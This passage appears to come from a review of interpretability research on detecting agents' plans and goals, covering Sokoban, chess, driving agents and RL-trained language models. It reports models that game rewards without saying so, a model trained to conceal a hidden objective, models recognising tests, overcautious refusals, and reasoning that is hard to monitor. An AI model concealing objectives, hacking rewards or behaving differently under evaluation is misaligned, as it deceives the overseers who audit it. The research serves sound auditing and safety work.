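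Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels in one network and found that a plan can be read from many of them without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different moves for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

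To test their labels, the researchers erased what each group of channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 channels they had identified as holding plans reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the number by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels.

The network builds its plans from the ends of each route:

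1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that an alternative can grow.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

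When the researchers forced the values at certain wall squares to be positive, the network tried to complete a route straight through the wall. They found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained independently.

They also compared editing the channels with editing the activations along a probe's direction. Editing the channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action more often. It succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the probe's direction. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. That seems too strong for box movements, where the difference is small.

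### Preferring the plan that finishes first

The training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so the agent should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. The researchers found that the agent normally takes short routes because the network extends all routes at about the same speed, so a short one is complete sooner. The strength of a route's activation does not reflect its length, although an observer would naturally infer from the agent's behavior that it values short routes.

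This suggested a test in which the two explanations conflict. The researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and wrote all but two squares of each into the network's starting activations. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter.

The test used a single level and an artificial starting state, so it gives little evidence of how often the agent takes a needlessly long route in ordinary play. But it does show that a researcher can learn something about an agent's preferences from how it selects plans. Watching the agent in normal levels would have suggested that it was minimising steps, which the training reward is meant to encourage.

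Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal search. They regard the strength of a route's activation as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The network certainly searches for routes, but it is less clear whether it has a value function in the ordinary sense. The activations don't depend on a route's length, and the researchers found that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes altered the network's choice of plan. They also cannot yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

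### Look-ahead in chess

A network can represent future moves without being recurrent. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studthe chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a search program. With the search switched off, the paper examines only the part of the network that proposes moves, which takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass.

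The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle's best line is at least three moves long, starting with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the third move when it is choosing the first.

A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A second experiment used activation patching, which replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing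 the activations on the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move, where the signal was weak but still present. Leela also seems to evaluate more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one of two good lines, the network often switched to the other. The results depended heavily on the type of position, for example on whether the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved.

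### Plans that the network does not follow

A forecast can be wrong even when the decoded plan is right. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% of which were forced checkmates.

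The look-ahead still worked. A probe could decode the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with the squares and connections involved made the winning move even less likely. But the later layers favoured quieter, safer moves, while 87.3% of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

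Someone who decoded the winning line would therefore have predicted the wrong move. The researchers also ran the search program that provides the network's training targets, and on average 93.1% of its effort went to the correct move. So the training objective would have favoured the winning move if these positions had come up in training. Playing safe looks like a proxy goal, because it normally helps to win games but here conflicts with winning. It may also be just a habit, and in either case the plan alone would not have revealed it.

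In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. As with the CoinRun agent that walked through the wall, the network's actions conflicted with its value estimates.

### Forecasting the next five actions

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much an agent's internal state helps predict its behaviour. They trained four kinds of Sokoban agent, then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

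Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the environment. For MuZero, the forecaster's accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when it could see the sequence of moves the agent had explored most often. Access to activations improved forecasts only moderately for a DRC agent, and did the same for IMPALA, which shows no signs of planning. A better forecast therefore does not by itself show that the activations contain a plan, since they may just describe the board in a more convenient form.

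The forecaster also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA agents did not improve these predictions. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents ignored the blue square because it had no effect on their reward. This is a serious limitation for safety, since an agent's activations may contain no information about a side effect that people care about.

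Running the DRC and IMPALA policies in an accurate learned simulator gave even better forecasts than reading the plans of the explicit planners. When the researchers made the learned models inaccurate, action forecasts based on the simulator generally worsened more than those based on the plans. Reading a plan is therefore most useful when a researcher cannot simulate the environment well.

### Plans in driving policies

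Most of this evidence comes from board games and puzzles. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on simulated cars. They compared policies trained to imitate recorded traffic with one trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the area around the car into 64 cells and used probes to predict which cell the car, or another vehicle, would occupy one to four seconds later.

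Probes could extract more information about other vehicles' future positions from the policies than from the raw input, but not much. For the simpler of the imitation policies, macro F1 stayed below 10%. Before collisions, the probes' signal concentrated around nearby vehicles only in the last second or so, probably too late to avoid a crash.

Jeon and colleagues then altered a policy's prediction for another vehicle and checked whether the decoded plan for the car changed. In some scenes the altered prediction put the other vehicle in the car's path, and in others it corrected a mistake. The plan changed in 61% to 64% of cases, depending on the policy. However, they assessed only the decoded plan, not how the car then drove. Given Leela's forgotten puzzles, we can't assume that the driving would have changed too.

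The study reveals more about what these policies rely on than about their goals. The reinforcement learning policy receives its destination as an input, so nobody needs to decode it. But when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, both the reinforcement learning policy and the simpler imitation policy left the road more often. They had apparently come to depend on other traffic in some way unrelated to avoiding it.

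### From known goals to unknown ones

None of these studies used a decoded plan to discover a goal the researchers did not already know. Sokoban has one goal, and the agents in these experiments pursued it. Taufeeque and colleagues hope their work will help others identify an agent's goal and correct goal misgeneralization, but they did not test it on an agent that had learned the wrong goal.

As with other probes, researchers also have to choose the concepts in advance, and Bush and colleagues chose theirs by hand to fit a game about moving things around a grid. The same concepts would suit the mouse, but the right ones are harder to identify for an agent that trades shares or writes software. Some agents may not have plans at all, such as a mouse that only tends to go up and right and so has no route to decode. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent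 memory, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether planning arises in agents and environments generally.

Sokoban would be a good place to try the missing experiment. If every target in training were next to a wall, an agent could learn either to push boxes onto targets or to push them against walls. The researcher would then give the agent a new level with the targets in the open and decode its plan before the first move. If the agent had learned to push boxes against walls, the planned routes might grow backward from squares beside the walls, and the researcher could notice this without having thought of that goal beforehand. Running the agent would be simpler here, but decoding the plan would be more valuable where letting the agent act is dangerous or where it fails before reaching its destination.

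## Goals of language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a Sokoban agent, which has the same task in every level, a language model gets a new task with each prompt. One of its goals is therefore usually written in the prompt, such as reaching a square, fixing a bug, or answering with an odd number. It is harder to find out what else the model pursues, and which goal it follows when the prompt conflicts with its training.

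A language model first learns to predict text, and it picks up many associations and habits before it receives any reward. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward therefore comes from a neural network, which is hard to interpret. If the reward model overrates length, the language model may learn to pad its answers. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not want. Unlike goal misgeneralization, it requires a flawed reward.

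A language model can also describe its own aims, but the description may be false or leave out what matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The user asks for a random odd number, but the instructions before the conversation include a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but when the line is included it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The paper notes that this behaviour is brittle, but the example shows why a model's own account is weak evidence about its goal.

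### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a task much like the mouse's. The model read a maze as text, with one token for each square, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. They used five maze sizes and six wall densities, and counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

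The share of correct moves fell from 97.3% in 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. A model that tended to head for one corner, as the mouse did, should have done worse in some orientations than in others.

The researchers then added a key, in three versions of the task:

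- **The key opens a door on the way to the goal.** The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.
- **There is no door, so the key is useless.** The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.
- **Two routes are equally short, and one has a useless key on it.** The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The second result is less dramatic than the 75% makes it seem. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal, so mistakes toward the key made up only about 2% of all moves. Many such mistakes would also occur by chance, because two of the four directions bring an agent closer to any object outside its row and column. The third version is better evidence of attraction, since a model unaffected by the key should take each route about half the time, unless it favors one side for another reason. The model reached the goal slightly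 less often with the key present (71.4%, versus 75.5% without it), but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have picked up this association from its training text, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests collected useless keys because of its training reward. The instructions given to GPT-OSS-20B also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have made the key seem relevant. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the object a neutral name, such as "pebble", and seeing whether the attraction disappears.

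### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after the reasoning, and trained probes to recover a map of the maze and the model's next ten moves from these activations. The map probe took the activations and one square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the maze.

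| What the probe had to recover | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

Reading the map required a non-linear probe, which correctly identified 75.7% of the squares in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map was also imprecise. The probe found the goal in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Still, its best single guess was on average less than two squares from the true position.

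Reasoning seems to replace information about the maze with information about the next step. The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Random guessing would get five moves in a row right only 0.1% of the time, but routes often run straight, so always predicting five moves in the same direction would do better without any knowledge of the plan.

Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

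This is plausible, but overall the decoded map does not explain the model's behaviour better than the real map does. Averaged over the five sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded one. The moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real one when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but almost any series of moves would fit better with more positions to choose from.

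It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the maze tokens or the token just before the answer. But in the mouse's network, changing one number could redirect the mouse.

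In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) probed for success instead of position. Their agent, a version of Llama-2-7B trained on demonstrations rather than rewards, carried out household and science tasks in two text-based simulators. They labeled each step by sampling the agent's possible continuations from it and measuring how well those did. Linear probes separated successful steps from failing ones with high accuracy, and pushing the activations in the "success" direction improved the agent's performance in preliminary tests. As with the value probes on robots, the researchers defined success, so these probes could show that an agent is failing at its assigned task but not that it is succeeding at another.

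### Inferring what a model values from what it writes

Inverse reinforcement learning offers a way to look for goals that the prompt does not state. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, follow work by Joselowitz and colleagues in using it to work backwards from behaviour to the objectives that training instilled. They gave language models short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks for an opinion. The model chose from eight phrases, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The researchers assumed that a speaker values each phrase *u* according to a weighted sum:

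$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms stand for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and being seen to strike a certain balance between the two. A speaker is more likely to choose a phrase the more it values that phrase. Fitting the weights ω to a model's choices gives an estimate of the model's priorities.

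Murthy and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI known goals by prompting them to be informative, to be kind, or to balance both. The fitted weights shifted in predictable ways, and by more than they do for people given the same goals. The researchers also followed eight training runs that combined two base models, two sets of feedback data and two training algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm, so some of a model's priorities may come from its earlier training and not from the reward. However, the method can only weigh values that someone has written into the formula, so it would still assign three weights to a model that chose phrases because they were short.

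### Recovering a reward by comparing two models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do not name the values in advance. They compare a model's responses before and after RLHF, and look for a reward that would explain the change. RLHF usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model π<sub>0</sub>. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal tuned model π<sub>E</sub> gives a response τ to a prompt *x* with probability

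$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

where *R* is the reward and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore makes a response more common to the extent that it earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, a short one and a long one, and that β is 1. If the long response becomes more common, rising from 20% to 60%, its probability has tripled, while that of the short one has halved from 80% to 40%. The difference in reward is log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79 in favour of the long response. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels.

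There are too many real responses for this calculation, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. The score the network learns to give each response is the recovered reward.

To test this, they tuned Llama-2-7B with five existing reward models, so they knew all five training rewards. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. The same response scored higher under both rewards in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs.

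New models were also trained on the recovered rewards. On average, GPT-4 preferred their responses to the tuned model's 48.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. It preferred the original model's responses to the tuned model's 18.2% of the time, and those of a model trained to imitate the tuned model's responses 38.5% of the time.

The recovered reward is another neural network, so Beigi and colleagues break it into parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it:

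$$\hat R(x,\tau) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,\tau) + c$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* and ω<sub>*i*</sub> is its fixed effect on the reward. The result resembles the reward bars that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, but the parts come from the network, and a language model names them afterwards. The researchers flag a feature as hacking if its contribution to the reward on known examples of hacking is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

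A model biased towards long answers had 22 flagged features, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats. An overcautious model had 19, including ones for refusal phrases and hedging. A score based on these features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best simple rule, which judged responses by length, reached 0.79, and only for the length bias.

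Retraining the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. It still refused harmful requests about as often as before (91.2%, up from 89.8%). This is good evidence that the features were involved in the unwanted behaviour.

The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have noticed the problem. Any tendency that the two models share also cancels out, which matters more for finding goals than for repairing known faults. If Llama had tended to seek useless keys both before and after RLHF, the recovered reward would not reflect it.

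Also, agreement with the training reward is the right test only if training worked. If a model learned a proxy goal, as the corner-seeking mouse did, its responses to prompts like those in training might not reveal the difference.

### Audits of a model with a hidden objective

One way to get a known goal that differs from the apparent one is to train it into a model deliberately. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The training had two stages:

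1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented study from the University of Oxford, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

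The other five preferences help distinguish a goal from a set of habits, because nobody trained the model to act on them. If it acts on them anyway, it must be applying what it read about reward models.

Auditors investigate such a model without being told its objective. They succeed if they find the common cause of its odd behaviours, not just a single behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model so that others can try the audit.

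In earlier audits, success depended heavily on the sparse autoencoder's training data. Bricken and colleagues built an automated auditor, a language model that could question the target and use tools. The auditor succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained without the documents about the invented study. The autoencoder was supposed to read the target's activations, but it may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

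### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool on the same target. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, which both start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

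$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

AR stands for the reconstructor. The idea is that a description from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the same information. The main advantage over a probe is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. Nothing in the formula makes the descriptions readable, so the researchers first train both networks on ordinary summaries of text. The reconstructor recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations from the finished descriptions.

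The main result comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to find a target model's hidden objective using different combinations of tools. Without access to training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the paper's new tool, which describes activations in words, and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

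The other combinations show how much each kind of evidence contributed:

- **Behaviour.** Conversation revealed individual quirks, but seldom what connected them. The new tool did not significantly increase the number of quirks found.
- **Training data.** With only the data from the first stage, searching for "reward model" led almost immediately to the invented study, and the new tool gave no benefit. With the data from both stages, auditors did worse, because they tended to search the second stage. There the new tool did help.
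- **Activations.** Sparse autoencoders trained on general data found features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. They did not reliably help in any combination.

Recovering the objective in 15% of attempts is a modest success, but the comparison with 3% is encouraging because a real audit may have no incriminating document to find. Some details weaken this evidence. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the invented study, and some of its descriptions may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation it was given. The result also depended on the layer, since a version trained two thirds of the way through the network produced descriptions that mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from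 inside the model, after they found that the old scheme undervalued it.

The marking scheme also accepted reports that showed the target had learned about its own biases as a documented phenomenon. This is closer to a belief than a goal, because a model could represent the invented study without pursuing what reward models rate highly. Here, the second stage of training had established the link between that belief and the target's behaviour, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to test the link separately.

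Editing the descriptions can provide such a test. In the odd and even numbers example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of one activation, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so this is evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its answer.

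### How far to trust the text

The descriptions often contain false details. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims tended to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, and their error rate may differ.

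Researchers can instead train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. This is convenient for testing a particular suspicion, but the wording of a question can influence the answer. In tests, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%.

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations indicated that it recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. According to Anthropic, the figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary use. These figures are useful for comparing tests but are not exact rates, because the researchers counted a case if any one of 50 sampled tokens gave a sign of awareness. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic generally lowered the figures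 or left them unchanged.

Simpler tools can detect a particular kind of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking in three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers compared average activations on simple code examples and found a direction associated with cheating. Probes for this direction caught cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

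Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. The direction also responds strongly to ordinary text about cheating, such as a passage on computers designed to do well in speed tests. This supports the direction's label, but it also means that a strong response alone doesn't show whether the model is cheating or reading about cheating.

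Developers have a growing need for such tools, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey argues that because written reasoning is becoming less dependable, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude models before release, but in May 2026 it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training,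 because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read.
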